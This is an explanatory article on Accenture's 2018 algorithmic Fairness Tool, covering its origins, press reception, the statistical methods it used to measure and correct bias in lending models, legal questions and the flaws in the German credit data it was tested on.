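# Accenture's 2018 algorithmic Fairness Tool: method, pilots and reception

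## What Accenture announced and how the press reported it

Accenture's Fairness Tool is a program for finding and reducing bias in classification models, which sort cases into classes such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Accenture, a multinational consulting firm, announced the prototype in June 2018, and Rumman Chowdhury, the firm's head of responsible AI, presented it. Later that year she described it in a newspaper article with Narendra Mulani, who led the firm's AI business. Their article *Auditing algorithms for bias* (2018) lists three steps: searching for hidden links between variables, comparing a model's errors across groups, and equalizing the rate of one kind of error across groups.

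### Bias without a column for race

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loan records and decides that race should play no part in its decisions. Race is then a sensitive variable, a trait such as sex, age or race that the user says should not drive the decision. Deleting the race column before training often changes little, because other columns carry much of the same information. A trade-press report on the tool, Insurance Journal's *Accenture Offers Way to Erase Gender, Racial, Ethnic Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), used the postcode as its example. It explained that where people of different races live in different districts, a postcode is a good guide to race, so a company that wants an unbiased model has to deal with the postcode as well.

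Suppose that 80 of 100 black loan applicants live in the north of a city, compared with 20 of 100 white applicants. Loans in the north have gone badly in the past, perhaps because the district is poor or because the bank's staff used to offer worse terms there, so training attaches a penalty to the northern postcode. If the penalty is large enough to reject every northern application, the bank refuses 80 of the black applicants and 20 of the white ones, although nobody has entered anyone's race. The postcode is a proxy, a variable that carries information about a sensitive variable. Other proxies are harder to spot. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report*, which records the workshop where the tool began, gives salary and profession as proxies for sex, with shoe size as a less serious example.

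Researchers use the term disparate impact for unequal rates of favourable decisions between groups, even when a model leaves out the sensitive variable. The term comes from American employment law. In *A Framework for Translating Academic Research to Application*, Accenture's technical paper on the tool, dated August 2018, Chowdhury and three colleagues traced it to the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The court found that a practice could be "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" even if no one meant to discriminate.

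A model can also make mistakes at different rates for different groups. A bank can refuse someone who would have repaid, or it can lend to someone who will default. The second mistake is a false positive, a "yes" where the right answer was "no". The false positive rate is the percentage of applicants who would default that the model approves. Suppose 40 of the men and 40 of the women who apply would default. If the model approves ten of those men and two of those women, its false positive rate is 25% for men and 5% for women, so the bank is treating unreliable men more leniently than equally unreliable women.

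Whether a false positive harms or helps the person concerned depends on what a positive result means. Insurance Journal's report mentioned a bail algorithm that, according to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, wrongly marked black prisoners as at high risk of reoffending at twice the rate it did white prisoners. Those false positives harmed the prisoners, whereas a loan applicant who is wrongly approved benefits, at least until repayment is due.

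### From a new post to a public showing

Chowdhury, a data scientist who trained as a social scientist, started at Accenture in January 2017 in a new post. She described it to Joshua New in *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*, an interview for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. She said that nobody knew at first what the job would entail, and that she spent the first year raising awareness and planned to act in the second. Her mandate was to "actually build solutions and create a business out of it", and she wanted to show that responsible conduct and good business went together. She hoped to produce a new prototype every quarter, and the next was to be a tool for explaining AI decisions. She said that most companies do not build their own AI and need some way to judge the bias in what they have bought.

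Insurance Journal quoted her as saying that clients were already telling Accenture they did not know how to think about the economic, social and political effects of their algorithms, and that they wanted help with checks and balances. Accenture was selling the tool, and she gave no figures for this demand, but cases like the bail algorithm had given companies reason to worry.

The commercial purpose also shaped the product. According to Accenture's paper, a method from the research literature could go into the tool only if it could cope with growing demand, fit the software that clients already ran, and be used by a general data scientist with little training. Chowdhury and her co-authors wanted a tool that would not slow anyone down, observing that companies often regard ethical checks as an obstacle to progress.

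Work began early in 2018. Chowdhury told New that the inspiration was a talk by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on 21 definitions of fairness. Accenture chose two of the 21 to work with, then took its problem to a Data Study Group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. At these week-long events, researchers work on practical problems from outside organisations. This one ran from 16 to 20 April 2018.

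Accenture wanted the participants to organize the literature on fairness into a manageable form and to design charts that would help people discuss fairness during a project. It also needed a way to measure and reduce unfairness that showed the loss of accuracy and the financial cost, and it wanted something flexible enough for many kinds of analysis. The group worked on one case, credit decisions in retail banking.

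The Alan Turing Institute's report puts the team at fourteen people but describes only twelve. Most were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, from fields including neuroscience, particle physics and network security. The only Accenture employee among the twelve was Caryn Tan, who managed the firm's responsible AI practice in the UK and explained to the others how it worked with clients. Chowdhury is not listed. Accenture's August paper, which Tan co-wrote, acknowledges the other eleven and Peter Byfield, who may be one of the two members the report does not describe.

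Accounts differ slightly on who made the tool. Chowdhury and Mulani wrote that an early prototype came out of the study group. In a later flyer, *Algorithmic Fairness*, Accenture said it created the tool after a "research hackathon" with the institute. The participants claimed only to have laid the groundwork. They reviewed the literature, ran experiments and sketched charts, but ran out of time before they could build an interactive slider for setting the error rate. The August paper suggests that their share was large, since whole passages match the Turing report almost word for word, including a remark about a method that "we" did not focus on in the Data Study Group.

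Chowdhury first showed the tool in public on Tuesday 12 June 2018 at CogX, an AI conference in London, less than eight weeks after the study group ended. Many of the group's ideas came from papers that had not been peer reviewed, and its members had advised further research and testing before anyone built those ideas into processes that affect people. The demonstration did not go against this advice, because it affected no borrowers, but the advice would have been useful to prospective buyers.

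### The coverage

The first report, Axios' *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair*, appeared on 8 June, four days before the showing. It described the Turing study group and placed the tool among similar efforts at Facebook and the recruiting company Pymetrics. It also described the tool's limits more precisely than any other early press report. The tool worked best on classification models and needed fixed variables rather than continuous ones, so a user would first have to sort a variable like age into bands. Chowdhury was pleased that people without much coding experience could use the tool, since that would bring more of them into discussions of AI development. But she did not want anyone to think that "you can push a button and fix for fairness", and Axios added that correcting for bias can reduce accuracy.

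Jeremy Kahn's article for Bloomberg, dated 13 June, stayed in circulation longer. The trade site Claims Journal ran it the next day as *Accenture Unveils Tool to Help Companies Ensure Their AI Is Fair* (Kahn, 2018), and Insurance Journal carried it under the headline containing "Erase". Kahn included the postcode example, the remarks about client demand and an account of the London demonstration, in which a fairer model of German credit data was also more accurate. He wrote, in his own words, that Accenture used "a technique called mutual information that essentially eliminates the bias in algorithms". This cannot be right as stated, because mutual information only measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another and does not remove the link between them. Since Kahn did not quote Chowdhury on this point, it is unclear whether he simplified a more careful explanation of hers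 or she put it that way herself.

In the same article, she said nearly the opposite. She told Kahn that people seemed to want "a push-button solution that will somehow magically solve fairness", and that this was unrealistic. She said the tool's value lay in its charts, which let users see that fairness and accuracy often conflict, though not always. She added that, according to academic research, a large gain in fairness often requires only a small loss of accuracy. Insurance Journal's text includes no figures for any of this.

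Like Accenture's staff, the article used "predictive parity" to mean equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. In the research literature, the term means equal positive predictive value, which requires the share of positive predictions that are correct to be the same in every group. A bank could meet one of these standards and fail the other, so a reader who looked the term up would have misunderstood what the tool equalised.

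*Accenture Working On 'AI Fairness Tool' As Part Of Larger Machine-Learning Ethics Package*, CRN's story for the IT trade, added that the tool was still in beta testing and that finance and health-care companies had shown early interest. Chowdhury described the tool's three parts to CRN, and her language there was less guarded. She said that once the user had picked the sensitive variables, the tool "actually removes that bias from the variable". She was more careful a little later, saying that after the correction of false positives "there's still bias", but it looks the same for every group. Accenture made both the large promise and the modest one, sometimes in the same conversation, so it would be unfair to blame headline writers for all of the overstatement.

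Axios, Kahn and CRN quoted only Chowdhury about the tool itself. None reported trying the software, speaking to a client or asking an outside statistician about the method. Their articles are good evidence of what Accenture said in the summer of 2018 but very weak evidence that the tool worked.

New came closest to a challenge when he told Chowdhury that the tool would help only with certain kinds of models and data, and asked what it would take to make it more general. She said she would love to do that, and mentioned the restrictions on what companies can deploy and her search for research partners. She said the tool leaves the definition of fairness to its user because it was not her role to tell people what morality is, and because an engineer should not have to make such heavy decisions alone. She thought the results should go up to managers, who would set the direction. Her description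 of the error rate was imprecise. She told New it was the portion of people granted a loan who should not have been, which, taken literally, is the share of approved borrowers who default. Accenture's August paper gives the standard definition, which is the share of people who were approved among those who should have been refused.

### The critics

In December 2018 the AI Now Institute, a New York University research centre that studies the social effects of AI, criticised this whole class of product and mentioned Accenture by name. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) listed the large technology companies' bias tools and went on: "Even Accenture, a consulting firm," had built software to help clients understand and "essentially eliminate the bias in algorithms". The charge against Accenture in particular is weak, because the second quotation is Kahn's own paraphrase,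 taken from his article, and the report does not mention the push-button warning printed a few paragraphs later in that article.

Their general argument is stronger. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that researchers usually know the limits of a fairness measure, but the people who apply it may ignore those limits when they want a quick fix, and may then treat a corrected model as safe. Insurance Journal's headline is a small example of how quickly a caveat can be lost. Chowdhury wanted people other than data scientists to use the tool, which adds to the worry because they are the least likely to notice what a chart leaves out. The critics also thought that such tools let a company avoid slower and more expensive kinds of review, and distract from whether it should be using the model at all. They argued that a crime-prediction system may be accurate and free of statistical bias but still be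 unjust if the police use it to harass the neighbourhoods it identifies.

Chowdhury could have accepted much of this criticism. The AI Now researchers wanted strong disclaimers that no automated method can be relied on to remove bias, and she had given similar warnings since the first interview. They disagreed about what would happen after a company bought the tool. Chowdhury expected its charts to start a debate within the company about its obligations to the people it was sorting, while the critics expected the purchase to end that debate. Neither side offered evidence from a company that had used the tool.

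Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the AI Now report, discussed fairness tools in *Ethics & Accountability in AI and Algorithmic Decision Making Systems*, a talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He saw value in fairness measures as aids to diagnosis and debate, but objected to companies "marketing poorly validated tools" as quick fixes, which he thought would deepen distrust among the organisations that buy such software. His abstract does not name Accenture, but its tool was part of the market he was describing. By 19 September 2018 such commercial products were "coming hot and heavy", according to a tweet shared by PennNETS (2018), a University of Pennsylvania account. The tweet gave Accenture's tool as its first example. The same day, Vanian (2018) mentioned the tool in half a sentence of *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*, an article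 for Fortune, and noted that nobody could tell how the products compared because no outside organisation had formally reviewed them.

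## How the tool measured and corrected bias

Chowdhury and Mulani described each of the tool's three steps in a few sentences, without formulas. The mathematics comes from the Alan Turing Institute's report, which covers only the prototype that the study group worked on in April 2018. Accenture's later version for clients may have differed, and some of Chowdhury's descriptions do not match the study group's definitions.

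### Finding hidden links

The study group used mutual information to measure how closely two variables are related. The measure compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if the variables were independent:

MI(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of people who have both values, p(x) and p(y) are the shares who have x and y respectively, and the sum runs over every combination of values. If the variables are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits.

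In a hypothetical group of 50 men and 50 women, 10 men and 30 women work part-time. If part-time work were independent of sex, 20 men and 20 women would work part-time. In the mutual information sum, the part-time men contribute −0.100, the full-time men 0.166, the part-time women 0.175 and the full-time women −0.117, for a total of about 0.12 bits.

The highest possible value varies from one pair of variables to another, so the study group divided each result by the smaller of the two variables' entropies. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable's value is before anything else is known. Here it is 1 bit for sex and 0.97 bits for working hours, so dividing by 0.97 gives a result of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with a result this low, anyone who guessed that the part-timers were women and the full-timers men would be right about 70 of the 100 people.

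The calculation needs categories, so the study group sorted continuous variables into at most five bins, each with the same number of people. This probably explains why Axios reported that the tool needed fixed variables. Binning hides any differences within a bin. The method also examines only two variables at a time, so it could miss cases where salary and profession together predict a person's sex well but each alone predicts it poorly. As further work, the group suggested searching for the variables that matter most in predicting sex.

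Chowdhury told CRN that the tool removes bias from a variable, which conflates this measurement with a repair that the study group treated separately. She and Mulani also wrote that the first step quantifies each variable's effect on the model's output. That effect is different from the variable's link to race, because a postcode can be closely linked to race in a model that gives the postcode no weight. The study group did not document any measure of a variable's effect on the output.

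### Evening out approval rates

To test for disparate impact, the study group compared a model's approval rates for men and women. Users could require equal rates or accept a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The 0.8 comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), which adapted an "80% rule" advocated by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, a bank that approves 60% of men must approve more than 48% of women. Feldman and colleagues noted that failing the test is not in itself illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity.

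They also devised a way to check whether a data set makes such a gap possible. The checker tries to predict each person's sex from the other columns. If even the best predictor does badly, no model trained on those columns can produce a large gap. The score is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups:

BER = ½ [ P(predicts "woman" | man) + P(predicts "man" | woman) ]

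Guessing by coin toss gives a balanced error rate of 0.5. In the part-time example, predicting "woman" for every part-timer and "man" for everyone else is wrong for 20% of the men and 40% of the women, so the balanced error rate is 0.30. The Turing report misprints the formula as an average of correct predictions, which would give 0.70 and make data that reveals gender look safe.

The check flags bias when the score falls below ½ − β/8, where β is the share of women approved. Suppose a bank lends to all full-time workers and nobody else, and so approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women. The threshold is then 0.45, and the score of 0.30 is well below it, so the check flags the bank's rule. A poor predictor would miss the problem, and the study group warned that choosing the wrong predictor makes the score inaccurate.

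Feldman and colleagues repair the data by replacing each number with the one at the same rank in a distribution that all groups share. With two groups, the new number can be the midpoint between the two groups' numbers at that rank. The table shows the yearly incomes, in thousands, of three men and three women.

| Rank within sex | Men, original | Women, original | Men, half repair | Women, half repair | Both, full repair |
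|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 20 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Middle | 40 | 30 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Highest | 60 | 40 | 55 | 45 | 50 |

After full repair, income can no longer be used to predict sex, but a bank can still favour the higher earners within each sex. Repair does change how men rank against women, so a man and a woman who both earn 40 enter the model with incomes of 35 and 50 respectively. The study group understood the method to preserve applicants' ranking by creditworthiness, but said it had not verified this. Feldman and colleagues guarantee only that the method preserves the order within each group, one column at a time.

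Their repair also works only on columns with a natural order, and they dropped the other columns from their experiments. Profession, one of the study group's examples of a proxy, has no natural order. Neither does postcode, the example in the press coverage, and the study group did not explain how to repair it.

The method does not change the recorded outcomes, but the study group referred to outcomes that the repair had flipped. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents the version in IBM's toolkit, also describes it as changing the labels.

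A full repair can make a model less accurate. In tests by Feldman and colleagues, it lowered a model's balanced accuracy (one minus its balanced error rate) from about 74% to 72% on American income data, but to the level of random guessing on the German credit data. The study group advised users to compare several degrees of repair before choosing one.

Chowdhury described this step differently. She and Mulani wrote that it examines how a model's errors fall across groups and makes them more even, to a degree that the user sets. She also told CRN that the question was whether the error distribution differs between men and women. The adjustable degree sounds like Feldman's repair, but that repair aims for even approval rates, not even errors. A bank could approve half of each sex by choosing reliable men and unreliable women, a weakness of even approval rates that *Equality of Opportunity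 in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) pointed out. A model that makes no errors will approve men and women at different rates if they repay at different rates. Accenture may have changed the step after April, or Chowdhury may have been speaking loosely.

### Separate cutoffs

The third step comes after training. A lending model usually gives each applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cutoff. The study group drew on work by Hardt and colleagues and set a separate cutoff for each group of applicants.

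In the earlier example, the model approved ten of the 40 men who would default and two of the 40 women who would default. A user who wants a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes raises the men's cutoff until only four of those men pass and lowers the women's until four of those women pass. As a result, some men who would have repaid also lose their loans, and some women who would repay gain them.

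Setting a separate cutoff for each group works with any model that produces a continuous score, without retraining. But one cutoff per group controls only one rate per group, so the true positive rates may still differ once the false positive rates match. Reliable women may then have a worse chance of a loan than reliable men. Hardt and colleagues proposed a standard to address this, called "equal opportunity", which requires equal true positive rates. The study group covered it, but Chowdhury and Mulani mentioned only false positives, so their version guarantees only that men and women who will default are equally likely to get a loan.

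The study group admitted that separate cutoffs can be naive, because the proxies stay in the model. The third step can also undo the second. If a full repair has given men and women the same distribution of scores, different cutoffs will make their approval rates differ again.

The group preferred the false positive rate to the true positive rate because it thought a bank could measure only the former among later applicants. A bank can measure neither, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. By the group's own definition, the false positive rate is a share of everyone who would default, including people the bank refused. The bank can observe the share of its approved borrowers who repay, which is the positive predictive value.

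### Two meanings of "predictive parity"

The study group used "predictive parity" as researchers do, to mean equal positive predictive value, and called equal false positive rates "predictive equality". Chowdhury used "predictive parity" to mean equal false positive rates when she spoke to New, and the two names are easy to confuse. The version in Insurance Journal's report is stricter because it also requires equal false negative rates, and meeting it may require deciding some cases at random.

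The difference matters because the standards can conflict. In Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out an identity that holds for any group, where p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and TPR the false and true positive rates:

FPR = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × TPR

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans for two groups of 100 applicants, with base rates of repayment of 0.5 and 0.6. In both groups the model has a true positive rate of 0.8, so it approves 80% of those who would repay, and a positive predictive value of 0.8, so 80% of those it approves would repay. In the first group, the bank approves 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would default, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second, it approves 48 of the 60 who would repay and 12 of the 40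 who would default, a false positive rate of 0.30.

If the bank cuts the second group's false positive rate to 0.20 and leaves the true positive rate alone, it approves 48 good borrowers and eight bad ones. The positive predictive value rises to 0.86, so the two groups no longer have predictive parity in the researchers' sense. To keep that value at 0.8 with the lower false positive rate, the bank would have to approve only 32 of the 60 good borrowers, or 53%, compared with 80% in the first group.

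Chouldechova studied COMPAS, the risk-scoring system that ProPublica had investigated. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at the cutoffs that mattered, but its false positive rate was far higher for black defendants. COMPAS, which Insurance Journal used as an example of a biased algorithm, therefore already met the standard that Accenture's phrase normally denotes.

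### What the study group left out and what the user decides

A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else in a person's record, including influences that nobody has measured. The study group thought the idea could do real good but was too complex for a lightweight tool.

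The group experimented with constraints during training, which build the fairness requirement into the model as it learns. This works only for certain models, including logistic regression, which is common in banking. It was more accurate than separate cutoffs for the same degree of fairness. But it is harder to add to an existing system, and Chowdhury and Mulani's three steps do not include it. Accenture wanted a tool that fitted clients' software, which meant giving up some accuracy.

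Much of the result depends on the user, who chooses the sensitive variables, the degree of repair, the target false positive rate and how much accuracy to give up. The way people are grouped also affects the result. The study group divided the German applicants at age 30, whereas Feldman and colleagues divided the same people at 25 because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination there. Users can combine traits, for example to examine women under 30, but small groups give unreliable rates.

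### Is there legal precedent?

Chowdhury told New that Accenture settled on predictive parity partly because it had legal precedent, and she linked the tool's definition of fairness to disparate impact, a doctrine that concerns how often groups are selected. The doctrine gives some support to the approval-rate test in the second step, though Feldman and colleagues noted that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula". The doctrine gives no comparable support to equal false positive rates.

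American law also prohibits disparate treatment, which includes basing a decision on a protected trait. A bank that uses separate cutoffs has to know each applicant's group, and it may approve a woman and refuse a man with the same score. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) concluded that different loan thresholds by race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

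The repair in the second step has a similar problem, since it changes the same income to 35 for a man and 50 for a woman. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged a "circularity" in this. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no black candidate would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held in Ricci v. DeStefano that this was disparate treatment.

Hiding the trait from the model when it makes decisions does not solve this. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested the idea on simulated hiring data. Their model used hair length as a stand-in for sex, so some short-haired women missed out on a job and some long-haired men benefited. They showed that group-specific cutoffs are the most accurate way to equalise false positive rates, but described the legal status of these cutoffs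 as debated. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that such cutoffs are disparate treatment even when a system only infers the person's group.

A court might not treat every use of a protected variable as disparate treatment. Researchers often do, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), while the law looks at the context. Ho and Xiang saw a possible defence in government contracting cases, which allow race-based remedies for an institution's own past discrimination if it has strong evidence and fits the remedy to the harm. But they were writing mainly about public bodies, and none of Accenture's three steps measures a bank's responsibility for past harm. The tension also exists in Europe, where Accenture piloted the tool with an Irish bank. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) treats indirect discrimination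 in EU law as the counterpart of disparate impact, and warns that equality between individuals can conflict with equality between groups.

For American lenders, the precedent has weakened since 2018. Federal credit rules had referred to disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two organisations represented by NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund challenged the change in court on 29 October, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Act still bans race-based decisions, so separate cutoffs remain legally risky, and lenders now have less legal reason to adopt them.

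## What the tests and client pilots showed

Almost everything public about the tool's performance comes from one set of old German loan records. The study group ran its experiments on these records in April 2018, and Accenture used them again for its London demonstration. Client pilots followed, but Accenture's public description of the pilots contains no measurements.

### Experiments on the German credit data

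The German credit data cover 1,000 people, with 20 variables for each, including age, savings and credit history. The data label 700 of these people as good credit risks and 300 as bad. A model that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time, so a useful model has to do better. Approving everyone would also produce the same error rates for every group, since the model would approve every bad risk and refuse no good one.

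The team at the Alan Turing Institute first calculated the mutual information for each pair of variables and marked the links that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Twenty variables make 190 pairs, so about ten would be marked even if no two variables were related. The team did not mention correcting for this.

It then repaired the data with respect to sex and plotted each person as a point, before and after the repair. The horizontal position came from a linear model that predicted the person's sex, and the vertical position came from another that predicted the credit rating. Accenture reprinted the two charts in its August paper, and the caption said that the repair had mixed the groups better and "thus anonymized" them. That claim is too strong, because a different kind of model might still have predicted sex from the repaired data.

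To compare error rates, the group switched from sex to age. It trained a logistic regression model to estimate the probability that a person was a good risk. It then plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff, once for people under 30 and once for everyone else. The two curves differed, so the model did not separate good risks from bad equally well in the two age groups. The group named a statistical test for checking whether such a difference was more than chance, but did not report a result.

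The group had no time to build a slider that would have recalculated accuracy, cost and positive predictive value as the user moved it. The institute published the report on 5 February 2019, almost eight months after Chowdhury showed the tool in London.

### A fairer model that was also more accurate

In its August paper, Accenture wrote that overall accuracy rose when it equalized the share of wrong decisions across groups, and called this "a welcome but unexpected result". Insurance Journal had reported a similar gain in the London demonstration, though that gain came from evening out false positives and false negatives. Accenture charted each model's overall accuracy but did not discuss the size of the gain in the text, and Insurance Journal gave no figures.

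The result in the paper does not seem to come from the tool's third step. The chart Accenture cited compares models trained with fairness constraints, a method outside the three steps, although Accenture presented the result as a finding about separate cutoffs. Equal overall error rates are also a weaker standard than equal false positive rates. If a model wrongly refuses 20 of 100 young applicants and wrongly approves 20 of 100 older ones, both groups have the same error rate, but only young applicants are denied loans they should have received.

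Making a model fairer can also make it more accurate if the original model was making avoidable mistakes. Suppose a bank's model makes 20 mistakes about 100 older applicants and 35 about 100 younger ones, wrongly refusing 25 of the younger applicants and wrongly approving 10. The bank lowers the cutoff for younger applicants and approves 20 more of them, 15 of whom would repay. Mistakes about younger applicants fall to 25, which narrows the gap between the groups, and overall accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.5%. Accenture gave a similar explanation, saying that some groups were getting a chance at credit they would not otherwise have had. But if the original model's probabilities had been right, and it had approved everyone who was more likely than not to repay, any change to its decisions would on average have made it less accurate.

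A small dataset can also produce such a gain by luck. Suppose the group had tested two models on 300 people and the models disagreed on 20 of them, with the fairer model right on 12 and the other right on eight. The fairer model would be 1.3 percentage points more accurate, but 20 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The study group warned that fairness corrections can be sensitive to small changes in a dataset, and left testing this for later. Accenture said it would investigate the finding in future applications.

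Accenture also wrote that some degrees of correction lowered the bank's costs, because fewer borrowers defaulted and some people it had previously refused could now borrow. The dataset assigns a cost of five units to approving a bad risk and one unit to refusing a good one. With those costs, a bank should approve only people with more than a five-in-six chance of repaying (about 83%). If the original model used the common cutoff of 50%, raising it for everyone would have saved money. A proper test would compare the corrected model with the lowest-cost single cutoff, but neither the study group nor Accenture described one. Captions in both papers give different costs, five units for a true positive and one for a false positive, which would assign the highest cost to the bank's good loans. This may be a mistake in the caption.

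### What the data really contain

The results for sex have a more basic problem. Sex and marital status share one column in the data, which the study group split in two. This looked easy because each code seemed to apply to only one sex in the code table that came with the data, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The table listed one code for women who were divorced, separated or married, and another for single men.

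The table was wrong. According to the corrected version of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men and non-single women share a code, so anyone who relies on the old table will count single men as women. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, drew on a 2019 report by the statistician Ulrike Grömping and concluded that sex cannot be recovered from these data. They advised readers to treat any experiment that claims to recover it as "noisy at best". The problem affects many researchers beyond Accenture's, since Fabris and colleagues found the German data in 35 of the fairness articles they surveyed, making it the third most popular dataset in the field.

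The correction appeared in November 2019, too late for the study group. Researchers have had less excuse for using the old labels since then, but *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still uses them to sort the same people into men and women.

The study group also misread the final column, which records whether borrowers kept to the loan contract. It took the column to show whether the bank had granted a loan, and listed the lack of repayment data as a limitation. Elsewhere in the report, it correctly described a true positive as someone who had paid back a loan. All 1,000 people had received loans, from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975.

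The data include nobody the bank refused, so Accenture could not use the data to show that a fairer model gives credit to people who had been denied it. At most, the model stopped misjudging some borrowers who had already received a loan and repaid it. The study group understood the general problem and suggested that a bank lend to a random sample of people, whatever their credit scores, to get representative data.

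The 70% share of good risks is artificial too, because whoever drew the sample deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank normally had. This distorts some measures but not others. The table shows the results for a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, first on the sample and then on 1,000 ordinary borrowers, of whom 95% are assumed to repay.

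| | Sample, 70% repay | Ordinary borrowers, 95% repay |
|---|---|---|
| Good risks approved | 560 | 760 |
| Good risks refused | 140 | 190 |
| Bad risks approved | 120 | 20 |
| Bad risks refused | 180 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 79% |
| Cost in units | 740 | 290 |

Bad loans account for 600 of the 740 units of cost in the sample but only 100 of 290 among the ordinary borrowers, so a bank that chose its cutoff from the sample would refuse too many people. The two error rates are the same in both columns because one is calculated only among good risks and the other only among bad ones.

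The repair experiment and the measured links between sex and other variables are therefore unreliable. The difference between age groups is more reliable, because the data record age properly and the final column shows repayment, which is what a lender wants to predict. Even so, it describes borrowers from half a century ago who had already passed the bank's checks. If the bank was stricter with young applicants, the young borrowers in the data were safer than young applicants in general. The coding error may affect the gain in accuracy, but the study group and Accenture did not specify in their text whether the groups in that experiment were by age or by sex.

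### The pilots and what came after

In mid-2018, Accenture was preparing prototypes for government and banking clients. In the August paper, Accenture wrote that the tool could correct for one sensitive variable, but that early attempts to repair the data for several at once had damaged the model's predictions too much. Users would have to decide which variable mattered most. The press coverage missed this limit. "That's what this tool does for you," Chowdhury had told CRN, describing the error-rate step as a way to make sure that all genders, all races and all nationalities were treated equally.

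The only pilot Accenture has tied to a named client was with Allied Irish Banks. Accenture presented it at its Innovation Symposium in 2020, with a project team of four from Accenture and two from the bank. None of the six had been a named member of the study group or had written the August paper, so the tool had evidently passed to new people. The event flyer praises the bank's "multi-disciplinary approach" and says different teams in an organisation can use the tool's output. This is close to what Chowdhury had hoped for, but the flyer does not explain what the teams did with the output.

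It also does not identify the models the bank tested, and it gives no error rates or change in lending. A search found no measured results. Accenture's website lists a case study called "Fairness you can bank on", which may describe the same pilot. To show that the tool helped, the bank would need to report approvals and defaults for each group before and after using the tool.

Accenture kept promoting the ideas behind the tool. It attached the August paper to a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which argued that fairness assessments should be used to start conversations, not to "certify" a technology as fair. It partnered with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. Chowdhury left Accenture that November. By her account, audits took months, which suggests that a tool for the statistics would have saved only part of the work.

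Accenture's *Evolving financial services* describes the firm's later fairness work in Veritas, a consortium that Accenture set up with the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Veritas produced methods for financial firms to assess their own systems, including one for setting fairness objectives and planning how to reduce bias. Medb Corcoran, who had worked on the Irish pilot, was on the team. The description does not mention the 2018 tool, and it is unclear whether Accenture still offered the tool in 2025 or 2026.

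### Advice from Accenture's specialists in 2022

Two of the firm's specialists later recommended an approach that differs from the tool in several ways. *AI Fairness* (Bateni, Chan and Eitel-Porter, 2022) reviewed the main ways of defining and measuring bias. Ray Eitel-Porter was Accenture's global lead for responsible AI, Arash Bateni led its responsible AI work for human resources, and Matthew Chan was a doctoral student at Lancaster University. They noted that their opinions were not necessarily Accenture's.

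They begin with a university that is used to judging domestic applicants and makes more mistakes about international ones. They give no figures, but as an illustration, suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified. The university admits 45 qualified and five unqualified domestic applicants, and 35 qualified and 15 unqualified international ones. It sees only how the people it admitted perform, so it finds that 10% of its domestic students and 30% of its international students fail, and wrongly concludes that international applicants are weaker.

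The university then raises the bar for international applicants until only five unqualified ones get in. The false positive rate is now 10% for both groups. But if only 20 of the 50 qualified international applicants clear the higher bar, the university rejects 30 of them, up from 15, while it still rejects only five of the 50 qualified domestic applicants.

A bank could do the same damage with the tool's third step. In 2018, Accenture argued that equalising false positive rates makes a model stricter with favoured groups and more generous to the others. That is true if the favoured group starts with the higher false positive rate. But if the model has less information about a minority, the minority may have the higher rate, in which case its members face a stricter cutoff.

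In its August paper, Accenture had mentioned a related difficulty, called infra-marginality, and promised to deal with it in later versions. Suppose a bank approves everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. In one group, half the applicants have a 90% chance and half a 10% chance. In the other group, the chances are 60% and 40%. Half of each group would repay and the bank applies the same rule to everyone, but its false positive rate is 10% for the first group and 40% for the second. To equalise the rates, it would have to treat people with the same chance of repaying differently.

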